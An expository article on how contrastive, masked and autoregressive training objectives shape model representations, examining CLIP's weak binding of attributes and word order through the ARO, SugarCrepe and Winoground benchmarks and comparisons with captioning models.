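# Training objectives and the blind spots they leave in models with similar representations

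## Three training objectives and the claim that they lead to similar representations

A training objective is the quantity that a machine-learning model learns to optimise, such as the probability it gives to the next word of a text. During training, the model also learns a representation, which is the vector or set of vectors it computes from an input and uses to produce its answer. Models with different training objectives often learn similar representations, and some researchers expect the similarity to increase as models improve. Yet several well-known models make mistakes that seem to result from their particular training objectives.

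The captions "a red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words but describe different scenes. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI published in 2021, scores how well a caption fits a picture. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested it on pictures of simple coloured shapes, each paired with the right caption and the same caption with the colours swapped. CLIP chose the right caption 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It can tell red from blue and a cube from a sphere, but it is poor at binding, which means encoding which attribute belongs to which object. This is a blind spot, meaning a distinction that a model systematically fails to make in normal use although it does well on related tasks.

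### What each objective rewards

CLIP's objective is contrastive. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, describe two encoders, one for images and one for text, each of which turns its input into a single vector. Training takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for all N × N combinations, and pushes the N true pairs up and the rest down. *VeCLIP* (2023), a paper on better captions for CLIP training, writes out the loss. Apart from the random cropping of images, the half that runs over images is

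$$L_I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

where $u_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $v_k$ the vector of caption $k$, and $\tau$ a "temperature" that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The other half, $L_T$, swaps the roles of images and captions, and the full loss is the average of the two. Radford and colleagues let the model learn $\tau$ but capped $1/\tau$ at 100, so a gap of 0.01 in cosine similarity can shift the odds between two captions by a factor of about 2.7 at most.

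The loss falls when the true caption scores higher than the other captions in the batch, and captions outside the batch don't affect it. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs from a collection of 400 million. A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere will usually share its batch with captions about dogs, kitchens and bridges, so the words red, blue, cube and sphere are enough to pick out the right caption, whatever their order. If the batch does include the swapped caption, "a blue cube and a red sphere", a model that scores both captions alike has a loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, on that image. If that happens in one batch in a thousand, the confusion adds only about 0.0007 to the average loss, which is a very weak training signal.

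The minimum of the loss still rules the confusion out. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, derive the score that a loss of this form favours. With $\tau=1$ it is

$$g(a,b)=\log\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}+c(a)$$

or, in words, how much more often $b$ occurs together with $a$ than it occurs overall, plus a constant that depends only on $a$. The two captions may be equally common overall, but only one of them tends to accompany this picture, so the best possible scores differ. A contrastive model with enough data and capacity would therefore bind colours to shapes. If the objective is at fault, the fault must lie in how weakly it pushes, and in what a limited model does with a weak push.

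The history of CLIP fits this reading. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted the caption's words without their order. Replacing that baseline's prediction task with the contrastive one made learning another four times faster, and they chose their method for its training efficiency. But ImageNet has one label per photograph, so a model can do very well on it without learning which colour goes with which object.

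Masked prediction works on text alone. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced the standard example. Training picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the model has to recover them from the text on both sides. Of the chosen tokens, 80% give way to a special blank, 10% give way to a random token and 10% stay as they are, because the blank never occurs in later use. With $M$ for the chosen positions and $\tilde{x}$ for the altered text, the loss is

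$$L_{\text{masked}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid\tilde{x})$$

This loss rewards a good guess at each gap but not agreement between the guesses, because the sum treats every gap separately. For example, suppose both colours are masked in "a red cube and a blue sphere", and that in the training text the two colours always differ and either order is equally common. The best the model can do is give red and blue 50% each in both gaps. Filling the gaps independently from these probabilities produces "a red cube and a red sphere" a quarter of the time, and no term of the loss penalises this. At a masking rate of 15%, the model also hardly ever trains on text that is mostly blank, although a later variant, the masked diffusion model, trains at all masking rates to generate text.

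An autoregressive model, such as those of the GPT family, has what the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats as the ordinary task of a language model: it predicts each token from the context on its left. The probability of a whole text is then a product,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and the loss is minus its logarithm. By the chain rule of probability this product is exact, so the clash of colours that escapes the masked loss does count here: once the cube is red, the model can lower the probability of red for the sphere. What earns nothing is any merit a text has apart from its frequency. A model that matched its training text perfectly would repeat the errors in it as often as people make them. The terms also run in one direction only. "Paris is the capital of France" gives practice in predicting France from Paris, and none in predicting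 Paris from France.

### What a similarity score compares

Two models' vectors do not line up coordinate by coordinate. They may differ in length, and the order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get round this by comparing relations between inputs. They feed the same $n$ inputs to both models and collect the vectors as the rows of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, with each column shifted to have mean zero. The matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$ then holds the first model's similarity between every pair of inputs, and $YY^{\mathsf T}$ holds the second model's. Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how well the two agree:

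$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating one model's vectors, or scaling them all by the same factor, doesn't change the score, but stretching some directions more than others can. Kornblith and colleagues wanted the score to be sensitive to such stretches because one that ignored them all would give the same result for all full-rank representations once the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs.

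Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap measures how far two models agree on which inputs are closest to each other. For each input, one finds the $k$ inputs with the nearest vectors in each model, counts the inputs on both lists and divides by $k$. The score is the average over all inputs. If the three nearest neighbours of a photograph are a beach, a harbour and a lake in one model and a harbour, a lake and a street in the other, the overlap is two thirds. To compare an image model with a language model, one uses pictures with captions, giving the picture to the image model and the caption to the language model. Huh and colleagues used this score with $k=10$ after CKA had shown them only a very weak trend. They saw no need for models to agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

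Neither score measures what a model does with its vectors. In their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) distinguish representational similarity from functional similarity, which compares outputs. They point out that representations that seem similar can still yield different outputs.

### The convergence claim

Huh and colleagues argue that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They call this shared model the platonic representation, after Plato's allegory of the cave. In their analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world.

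Part of their evidence comes from 78 vision models, which they sorted by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could solve. The more capable models agreed more with one another. This is limited evidence about objectives, because 60 of the 78 were ResNets, a family of image networks, trained contrastively on images alone and differing mainly in their training images. One more had random weights. Only the remaining 17, all vision transformers, covered a range of objectives: classification, filling in masked patches, the self-supervised method DINO, and CLIP.

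Their other main result compares language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicts text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions match a vision model's nearest neighbours among the images. The overlap peaks at 0.16, so the two models share between one and two neighbours in ten. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give the overlap expected by chance as $k/(n-1)$, where $k$ is the number of neighbours compared and $n$ the number of captioned images. That is about 0.01 here. They also dispute how much of the convergence remains after a correction for model size. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or real differences. CLIP matched the language models best, but matched them less well after further training on ImageNet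 classification, so the training task still affects the representations at these scales.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, a representation that serves many tasks has to satisfy many constraints, and fewer representations satisfy them all. Second, larger models are better at finding the best solution. This brings two objectives together only "when different training objectives share similar minimizers", and the argument depends heavily on that condition. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove that, in an idealised world where every observation preserves all the information about the event behind it, contrastive learners from any modality arrive at the same similarities between events. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and they accept that the argument then holds only in part. On their project page, they add that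 the architectures and objectives for images and text have grown much alike, which could produce some of the agreement even without a shared reality.

If different objectives lead to the same representation, we can infer little about what a model can come to represent from the objective it was trained on. This weakens a common argument that language models don't understand anything because they only predict the next word. The same reasoning applies to CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. Failures that depend on the objective would be the natural evidence against the claim. Because the claim is about a trend, one failure in a model from 2021 would not refute it. The failure would have to persist in strong models and be caused by the objective.

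How much such a failure would refute also depends on how the claim is interpreted. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, distinguish a strong reading, that models recover the structure of reality itself, from a modest one, that they share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. They argue that alignment scores cannot establish the strong reading, because what a state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but sees no good reason to conclude that models share a model of reality. The blind spots also weaken the case for the modest reading, because the statistics of pictures and captions include which colour belongs to which object.

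### Four possible sources of a failure

Even when the training objective could explain a failure, the cause may instead be the data, the architecture or the readout, which is the operation that turns a representation into an answer. To tell these four possible causes apart, researchers can change one and hold the other three fixed.

Testing the effect of the objective means training two models on the same image-caption pairs with the same image encoder, one to match captions to images and the other to write captions. If the contrastive loss causes the matching model to confuse colours, the captioning model should be able to tell them apart.

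Keeping the contrastive loss fixed while changing the training pairs tests the effect of the data. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports this kind of experiment, using pairs of encoders trained from scratch on synthetic scenes of several objects. Once the training scenes covered enough combinations, the models learned a form of binding that generalized to objects they had not seen in training. Contrastive training can therefore produce binding, at least in a small synthetic setting.

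The architecture is a suspect because CLIP compresses a whole scene into one vector. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) offers a proof that a space of this kind cannot keep bindings apart if it also meets certain other reasonable demands, among them that a red car lies closer to a black car than to a ball. An object with an attribute then amounts to the object's vector plus a small step in the attribute's direction. In simplified form, with $x$ and $y$ for the objects, $a$ and $b$ for the attributes and $q$ for the size of the step, a scene with both objects gives

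$$(x+qa)+(y+qb)=(x+qb)+(y+qa)$$

and the information about which step belonged to which object has gone. The proof covers only spaces that meet its conditions, so it does not contradict the synthetic experiment; encoders that learn to bind must break at least one of them. A direct test would keep the pairs and the loss and let the model hold several vectors per scene.

Changing the readout does not require retraining the encoders. One can freeze them and replace the cosine similarity with, for example, a probe, which is a small classifier trained on the frozen encoders' vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues did this and recovered each object's colour from CLIP's image vectors, so in their data the information is present but the comparison between image and text misses it. However, the probe is itself trained, so its success does not show that the model uses the information.

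In practice, several factors change together. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and it averaged 79.6 on a set of language-understanding tests, against GPT's 75.1. They describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from the attention pattern, which covers the text on both sides of a word in BERT but only the preceding text in GPT. GPT's objective requires this restriction, because a many-layered next-token model that could use later text would have access to the word it has to predict. BERT also trained on a second task, judging whether one passage follows another, so the 4.5-point gap can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

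Data and objective are also hard to separate in contrastive training. The obvious remedy for the swapped colours is to add hard negatives to the batch, which are captions that are wrong only in the detail at issue. This changes the data and, in effect, the objective, because the loss compares the true caption with the other captions in the batch.

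## Word order in contrastive image-text models

The best-known evidence that contrastive models neglect word order comes from Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words*. They built a large test of word order, proposed an explanation for the poor scores of CLIP and similar models, and tried to remedy the problem with hard negatives. Later work confirmed that the models handle word order poorly but found serious flaws in both the test and the remedy.

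### The ARO test

ARO stands for Attribution, Relation and Order. Two of its parts use Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs annotated with objects, attributes and relations. For the relation part, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked for pairs of different objects, each at least a quarter of the photograph's width and height. They cropped the photograph to the smallest box holding both objects and filled in a template twice, so that the model has to choose between a true caption such as "the dog is behind the tree" and the swapped version, "the tree is behind the dog". They left out symmetric relations such as "near" because the swapped caption would also be true. The attribution part swaps attributes, so that the choice is between "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched ...". Together the two parts contain more than 52,000 cases.

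The word-order test takes captions from COCO and Flickr30k, two standard collections of captioned photographs. The model receives the original caption and four scrambled versions. One scrambles only the nouns and adjectives, one scrambles all the other words, and two rearrange the caption in groups of three words.

| Part of ARO (% correct) | Guessing | CLIP | BLIP | X-VLM | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
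| Relation | 50 | 59 | 59 | 73 | 24 |
| Attribution | 50 | 62 | 88 | 87 | 73 |
| Order, COCO | 20 | 46 | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| Order, Flickr30k | 20 | 59 | 37 | 47 | 13 |

BLIP, X-VLM and FLAVA are image-text models that other groups released in 2021 and 2022. Readers can't use the table to rank training objectives, because the tested versions of BLIP and X-VLM had extra training on COCO or Flickr30k, while CLIP had none.

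The order scores also show that "bag of words" is only an approximation. A model that ignored word order would score all five captions equally and could only guess, picking the right one about 20% of the time. CLIP picks it more than twice as often. FLAVA's 4% is far below chance, so it must respond to order too, regularly scoring a scrambled caption above the real one. But CLIP does not reliably use word order to work out which object is behind which, or which one is open.

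The relation scores weight each of the 48 relations equally, which hides how poorly the models did on most of the cases. "To the left of" and "to the right of" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 relation cases, and no model got more than 52% of either right.

### Why matching may not need word order

CLIP had done well on the usual tests of image-text models, many of which are retrieval tests. In COCO's version, the model ranks all the captions for each of 5,000 test images, and recall@1 is the share of images for which a correct caption comes first. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled all the words in every caption and ran the test again. BLIP's recall@1 fell from 81% to 69% and CLIP's from 50% to 34%. When the model had to find the image for a given caption instead, CLIP's recall@1 fell from 30% to 21%. A random guess among 5,000 images would be right 0.02% of the time. Cutting each image into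 nine tiles and rearranging them also left retrieval far above chance.

They describe most of these losses as marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its correct answers. Some of the loss may occur because scrambled text is unfamiliar to a model trained on intact captions. Training on text without order avoids this problem. They cite Tejankar and colleagues (2021), who trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of captions and found that they classified images about as well as models trained on intact captions.

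Their explanation builds on this, since contrastive training is itself a retrieval task in which the batch is the collection to search. As with the red cube and the blue sphere, the other captions in a batch nearly always differ in their words, so a model can reach a low loss while ignoring word order. Neural networks are known to learn such shortcuts when they work, so a contrastive model will probably not learn much about word order unless its batches contain captions that differ only in word order.

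They present this as a hypothesis, and the retrieval results don't support its strongest form, that word order doesn't help at all in matching captions to images. CLIP retrieves better with intact captions than with shuffled ones, so word order, or at least the phrases that shuffling breaks up, must help somewhat. The hypothesis also makes the testable prediction that the same loss should teach word order if the batches contain near-identical captions.

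### NegCLIP

To test it, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with a false partner for every caption. A program swaps two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases, so that a caption about a horse eating grass and a zebra drinking water may have the two animals exchanged. A batch of $N$ images now comes with $2N$ captions. Writing $v_k^-$ for the vector of the altered version of caption $k$, the image half of the loss becomes

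$$L_I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_k)/\tau)+\exp(\mathrm{sim}(u_i,v_k^-)/\tau)\right]}$$

The other half of the loss leaves out the altered captions because no image matches them. Scoring a caption and its swapped version alike now gives a loss of at least log 2 on every image, which rarely happens in ordinary training. For each image in a batch, they also added a similar one, drawn from its three nearest neighbours. They called the resulting model NegCLIP. As a control, they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO without these additions.

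| Test (% correct, or recall@1 for retrieval) | CLIP | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relation | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| ARO attribution | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| ARO order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| COCO retrieval, caption for image | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| ImageNet classification | 75 | 74 | 72 |

The gain on the order tests comes from the hard negatives, since the control, which was fine-tuned without them, got worse on those tests. But the tests scramble captions in much the same way as the training did. On the attribution test, where the model has to connect "open" with the door, NegCLIP beat the control by only six points.

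The scores for single relations are another reason for caution. With NegCLIP, the score rose from 54% to 75% for "in front of" but fell from 56% to 29% for "behind". Scores also rose for "on" and "on top of" and fell for "under" and "below". A model that had learned what these relations mean should have improved on both members of each pair, because they describe the same kinds of scene. The pattern fits a simpler change, a general preference for captions that name the nearer or upper object first. Much of the fall for "behind" also appears in the control, which scored 34%, so the preference may come partly from how COCO's captions are worded.

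### SugarCrepe

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found a more basic flaw in ARO. Many of its false captions make no sense ("the grass is eating the horse") or are ungrammatical, so a reader can reject them without seeing the picture. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and two similar benchmarks, text-only models that rate plausibility or grammar beat all 17 CLIP models tested.

Their replacement, SugarCrepe, takes its true captions from COCO. ChatGPT wrote the false ones, under instructions to keep them sensible and fluent, and people removed any that were also true of the picture. For each pair, Hsieh and colleagues computed how much more plausible and how much more grammatical the true caption was than the false one. They then discarded pairs until each combination of these two differences was as common as its reverse. After this step, the text-only models scored about 50%, no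 better than guessing. In the 7,512 cases, the false caption replaces a detail in the true one, adds a detail, or swaps two.

They then tested NegCLIP on both the old and new kinds of swapped captions, giving it two captions to choose from each time.

| Model (% correct) | Program-made swaps | SugarCrepe swaps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| Fine-tuned without hard negatives | 68.8 | 70.8 |
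| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| People | 100 | 99.5 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, hard negatives raised the score by about 26 points on the old swaps and by less than five on the new ones. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that NegCLIP had mostly learned to recognise badly made captions. This result is compatible with the shortcut argument, since the model could lower the new loss by rejecting the program's odd sentences without checking them against the picture. When Hsieh and colleagues trained a smaller network from scratch on COCO, hard negatives of the swap type raised its SugarCrepe swap score from 60% to 68%, so models do learn something from this method beyond the artefacts.

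Four of the 17 ordinary CLIP models come from DataComp, a project that trained models on sets of 13 million to 13 billion image-text pairs, with a larger network for the largest set. From the smallest of these four to the largest, accuracy on replaced objects rose from 57% to 96%, while accuracy on swapped objects rose only from 51% to 65%. Across all 17 models, the best scores were 67% on swapped objects and 75% on swapped attributes. One would expect these results if the training signal for word order were weak but not absent. Each score on swapped objects has a standard error of about three percentage points because SugarCrepe has only 246 object swaps.

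SugarCrepe's balancing step covers plausibility and grammar but no other clue in the text. In 2,754 of the cases, the false caption is the true one with something added, so it is usually longer, and a rule that always picked the shorter caption would do well on them without the picture. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (2025) investigates biases of this general kind in compositional benchmarks. The swap cases are less vulnerable to this rule because both captions contain the same concepts. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) raises another problem. Many of the improved models trained on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's images and captions, so some knowledge of the test may have leaked into the training. In the table, fine-tuning on COCO without any hard negatives added more than seven points on SugarCrepe's swaps, which is consistent with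 leakage, or at least with an advantage from familiar material.

Neither ARO nor SugarCrepe tests whether a model still accepts a caption after a harmless change. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) introduced hard positives to test this. These are captions reworded without changing their meaning, such as "the tree is in front of the dog" for "the dog is behind the tree". The paper reports that fine-tuning on hard negatives makes models reject such rewordings, which raises doubt about whether they have learned the meaning. This is unsurprising given NegCLIP's loss. Every altered caption in its batches is false, so the model can lower its loss by giving low scores to any caption that looks altered. SugarCrepe++, a later version of SugarCrepe, also includes correct captions with different wording, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient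 Fine-Tuning* relies mainly on that version.

### Winoground

An earlier test, *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), avoids the program-made captions. Four experts wrote pairs of captions with the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug", and found a photograph for each caption. The set has 400 of these examples. Each caption in a pair describes a different image, so a model can't do well using the captions alone.

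Let $s_{ij}$ be the model's score for image $i$ with caption $j$, where matching images and captions share a number. An example counts towards the text score if each image gives its own caption the higher score:

$$s_{00}>s_{01}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{11}>s_{10}$$

It counts towards the image score if each caption gives its own image the higher score:

$$s_{00}>s_{10}\quad\text{and}\quad s_{11}>s_{01}$$

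The group score requires all four inequalities, so both correct pairings must score above both wrong ones. With random scores, this happens in one case out of six, so chance is 16.67% for the group score, compared with 25% for each of the others.

CLIP had a text score of 30.75, an image score of 10.50 and a group score of 8.00. People, who judged one image and one caption at a time, scored 89.50, 88.50 and 85.50. No model beat chance on the group score, and the best, VinVL, got 14.50. Several of these models process image and text together in one network and were trained partly by filling in masked words, so this failure isn't limited to contrastive training. FLAVA's group score was 9.00 when Thrush and colleagues used its contrastive comparison of separate image and text vectors, and 14.25 when they used a matching score computed by layers that process both together.

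VSE++, an older two-encoder model whose loss concentrates on the most confusable wrong pair in each batch, scored no more than 4.50. Its training set was small, but the result also fits the shortcut argument, because even the most confusable wrong caption in an ordinary batch usually contains different words from the correct one.

*Why is Winoground Hard?* (Diwan, Berry and colleagues, 2022) examined all 400 Winoground examples and found that the benchmark tests more than word order. In some examples, the decisive object is tiny or out of focus. Others require outside knowledge, such as the fact that lizards are cold-blooded, or have a caption that fits both images about equally well. A few depend on a pun or an idiom, such as "fishing for compliments", and don't rearrange the same things. The paper found no such complications in 171 examples. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only for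 the puns and idioms and did much worse on the 171 plain examples, so its difficulty with word order remains when the complicated examples are removed.

Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP search all 800 captions for the one belonging to each image. It ranked the right caption first for 27% of the images and among the first two for 48%. A model that often finds the right pair of captions and then more or less guesses between them would produce similar figures. But for about half of the images, the right caption wasn't in the first two. Word order can't explain those failures, since only one other caption has the same words, and it can push the right caption down by only one place.

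### Test-time matching and the scoring rule

A group score of 8 where random numbers would get 16.67 needs an explanation. Suppose a model gives these scores to a Winoground example:

| | Caption 0 | Caption 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Image 1 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The model picks the right caption for each image. But image 0 scores higher than image 1 with both captions, so the model picks the wrong image for caption 1 and the example counts as a failure. If a model responds only slightly to word order, small differences like this between images will often decide the outcome. Its group score can then fall below chance even though its individual scores contain some information about the right answer.

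Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose a rule that uses this information. There are only two ways to pair two images with two captions one to one, and the model's answer is the pairing with the higher total. An example is correct if

$$s_{00}+s_{11}>s_{01}+s_{10}$$

In the table above, the totals are 0.57 and 0.55, so the answer is correct. Raising all the scores for one image or one caption by the same amount adds equally to both totals, so it doesn't affect the answer. Chance under this rule is 50%, which makes the new scores look better than they are. Zhu and colleagues applied both rules to Winoground and to ColorSwap, a test with the same layout that focuses on colour words and their order. They tested CLIP, two sizes of SigLIP (a more recent two-encoder model) and GPT-4.1 (a large generative model).

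| Model (% correct) | Winoground, group score | Winoground, matching | ColorSwap, group score | ColorSwap, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.67 | 50 | 16.67 | 50 |
| CLIP (B16) | 7.25 | 60.00 | 12.00 | 77.67 |
| SigLIP (B16) | 10.25 | 67.00 | 30.33 | 88.00 |
| SigLIP (L16) | 13.00 | 69.50 | 37.00 | 91.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 | 91.38 | 91.08 | 97.42 |

Under the usual scoring rule, two-encoder models in 2025 still scored below chance on Winoground, although SigLIP did better than CLIP. The failure looks smaller in the matching scores, but by very different amounts on the two tests. On Winoground, CLIP's matching score of 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score. On ColorSwap, the larger SigLIP is more than four fifths of the way there, so its scores contain a good deal of information about which colour word goes with which object.

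Zhu and colleagues argue that the group score systematically underestimates the models. They point out that training a model on its own chosen pairing can turn a correct matching into a correct group score. But by their own calculation, the same procedure lifts a model that guesses at random from 16.67 to 50, so the conversion isn't evidence of ability. It adds the information that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images. A person searching a photo library for a mug in some grass can't give the model that information, so the stricter group score is closer to normal use there. The same problem undermines their claim that GPT-4.1's 91.38 exceeds human performance. The human score of 85.50 comes from people who saw one image and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw both images and both captions together.

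The second half of the method retrains the model on the test itself, without using the true answers. It picks the groups where one pairing wins by a wide margin, treats those pairings as correct, fine-tunes the model on them and then repeats the process with a lower margin. CLIP's matching score on Winoground rose from 60 to 65, and the larger SigLIP's on ColorSwap rose from 91 to 96. The retraining also helped on SugarCrepe, where each case has only one image and the new rule makes no difference. These gains show that a short round of training can strengthen a weak response to word order that the model already has. But the captions and images in these groups were chosen because they are easy to confuse, so the retraining is another form of hard-negative training, and the higher scores don't describe CLIP or SigLIP as people normally use them.

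## Captioning compared with contrastive training

Researchers can also keep the captions and change the loss, instead of adding hard-negative captions to a contrastive model's batches. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained a contrastive model to match captions to images and captioners to write the captions, all on the same billion image-text pairs. The captioners did far better on captions with swapped details. But captioners also process images and score captions differently, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the loss is the cause.

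### How each model scores a caption

The pairs came from WebLI, a Google collection of web images with their alt-texts, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. Each model trained on nine billion examples, or about nine passes through the pairs. The B/16 image encoder cuts a picture into 196 patches and computes a vector for each.

The contrastive model, CLIP\* (the asterisk distinguishes it from OpenAI's CLIP), averages the patch vectors into one and compares it with the text encoder's vector for the caption by cosine similarity. The captioner, Cap, replaces the text encoder with a decoder that predicts the caption one token at a time, attending to all the patch vectors and the previous tokens. Its loss is the autoregressive loss conditioned on the image, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the image and $y$ the caption.

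The two models have almost the same number of parameters (192 million for Cap, 197 million for CLIP\*) and need about the same computing time per example.

In ordinary captioning, the decoder can often predict the rest of a caption from its first few words, so the encoder learns little about the image from the later words. A variant called CapPa replaces all the decoder's input tokens with blanks for 75% of training examples, so that the decoder has to predict every word from the image alone.

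To choose between two captions, Cap and CapPa compute the log-probability of each, given the image, and pick the higher. By the rules of probability, this score has two parts:

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\log p(y)+\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

The first part measures how plausible the caption is as text, regardless of the image. The second part is the score a model learns from contrastive training, up to a constant for each image. Even a perfect captioner and a perfect contrastive model would therefore rank some captions differently, and the captioner has an advantage when the false captions are implausible as text.

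The plausibility term can also reduce accuracy. When Tschannen and colleagues had the models name the object in ImageNet photographs without further training, CapPa got 52.7% right and CLIP\* 64.1%. A preference for common names over rare ones probably contributed to this gap, although the captioners were not tuned for the task. Captioners are also slow at this task, because the decoder has to process every class name for every image, while CLIP\* can compute the vectors for the names once and reuse them.

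### SugarCrepe, ARO and a decoder that sees no image

| Test (% correct, size B/16) | Cap | CapPa | CLIP\* | Decoder without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe, replaced detail | 88.2 | 87.7 | 82.0 | not reported |
| SugarCrepe, swapped details | 84.0 | 83.1 | 63.2 | not reported |
| SugarCrepe, added detail | 98.9 | 99.1 | 81.9 | not reported |
| ARO relation | 86.6 | 86.7 | 39.7 | 86.2 |
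| ARO attribution | 88.9 | 85.7 | 53.2 | 83.7 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 99.1 | 99.2 | 45.5 | 98.8 |
| ARO order, COCO | 99.0 | 98.8 | 37.0 | 98.7 |

The last column comes from a Cap model that Tschannen and colleagues trained without image input, so it can only estimate $p(y)$. It nearly matches the captioners on ARO. Image input adds only 0.3 points to Cap's score on the Flickr30k order test and 0.4 on relations, but about five on attribution. The captioners' lead on ARO is therefore weak evidence that they connect words with the right parts of a picture, and mostly shows that ARO's false captions are unlikely sentences.

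SugarCrepe's false captions are more natural, and Tschannen and colleagues call its results "strong evidence" that captioning teaches models things that contrastive models miss. The scores by category partly support this. When the false caption replaces an object, knowing which things are in the picture is enough to reject it, and CLIP\* beats Cap by 94.1% to 91.1%. Cap leads by 18 points when a relation is replaced and by 23 when attributes are swapped. A larger CLIP\* still scored only 65% on swapped objects and 68% on swapped attributes.

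Tschannen and colleagues assume that a model without images can only guess on SugarCrepe, but they give no score for their own image-blind decoder. Hsieh and colleagues balanced the test against two particular text models, so other models may still be able to pick out the true caption from the text alone. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving each pair of captions an unrelated image. They used multimodal language models that also score captions by their probability. The models still preferred the true caption in 64% to 67% of the cases with replaced or swapped details, compared with about 79% with the right image.

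Cap averages 86.5% over the same five groups of cases, and CLIP\* averages 74.5%. This 12-point gap is smaller than the advantage over guessing that Brown and colleagues' models got from text alone. Their models were trained on far more text than Cap's decoder, so Cap may get a smaller advantage from text alone, but that advantage could still account for a good part of the gap.

The 98.9% on added details deserves even less weight. Every extra token lowers a caption's log-probability, which favours the true caption because it is usually shorter. Brown and colleagues left the added-detail cases out of their averages because they can be decided from the text alone. One of CapPa's rare errors shows how much the wording matters. The true caption ended in "toliet", a misspelling of "toilet", and scored −62.1, while the false caption, with "decorated toilet", scored −49.8. With the spelling corrected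 and the same picture, the true caption scored −36.8, higher than the false one.

### Giving both encoders the same readout

The text advantage is only one difference between the models. CLIP\* must compress the whole image into one vector before comparing it with the caption, whereas Cap's decoder can attend to the patch vectors for each word. To compare the encoders, Tschannen and colleagues froze them and trained a new decoder of the same design on each, which could attend to all the patch vectors.

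| Test, with the encoder frozen | CapPa | CLIP\* |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (%) | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| VQAv2, questions about photographs (%) | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| GQA, questions about photographs (%) | 55.7 | 54.8 |
| OCR-VQA, questions that require reading text (%) | 62.2 | 56.5 |

The encoders perform similarly except on questions that require reading text. There is nothing here like the 21-point gap on swapped captions, but these tasks do not test binding on its own. A model can answer many questions about a photograph by knowing which objects are in it, so an encoder that mixed up the objects' colours might lose only a point or two.

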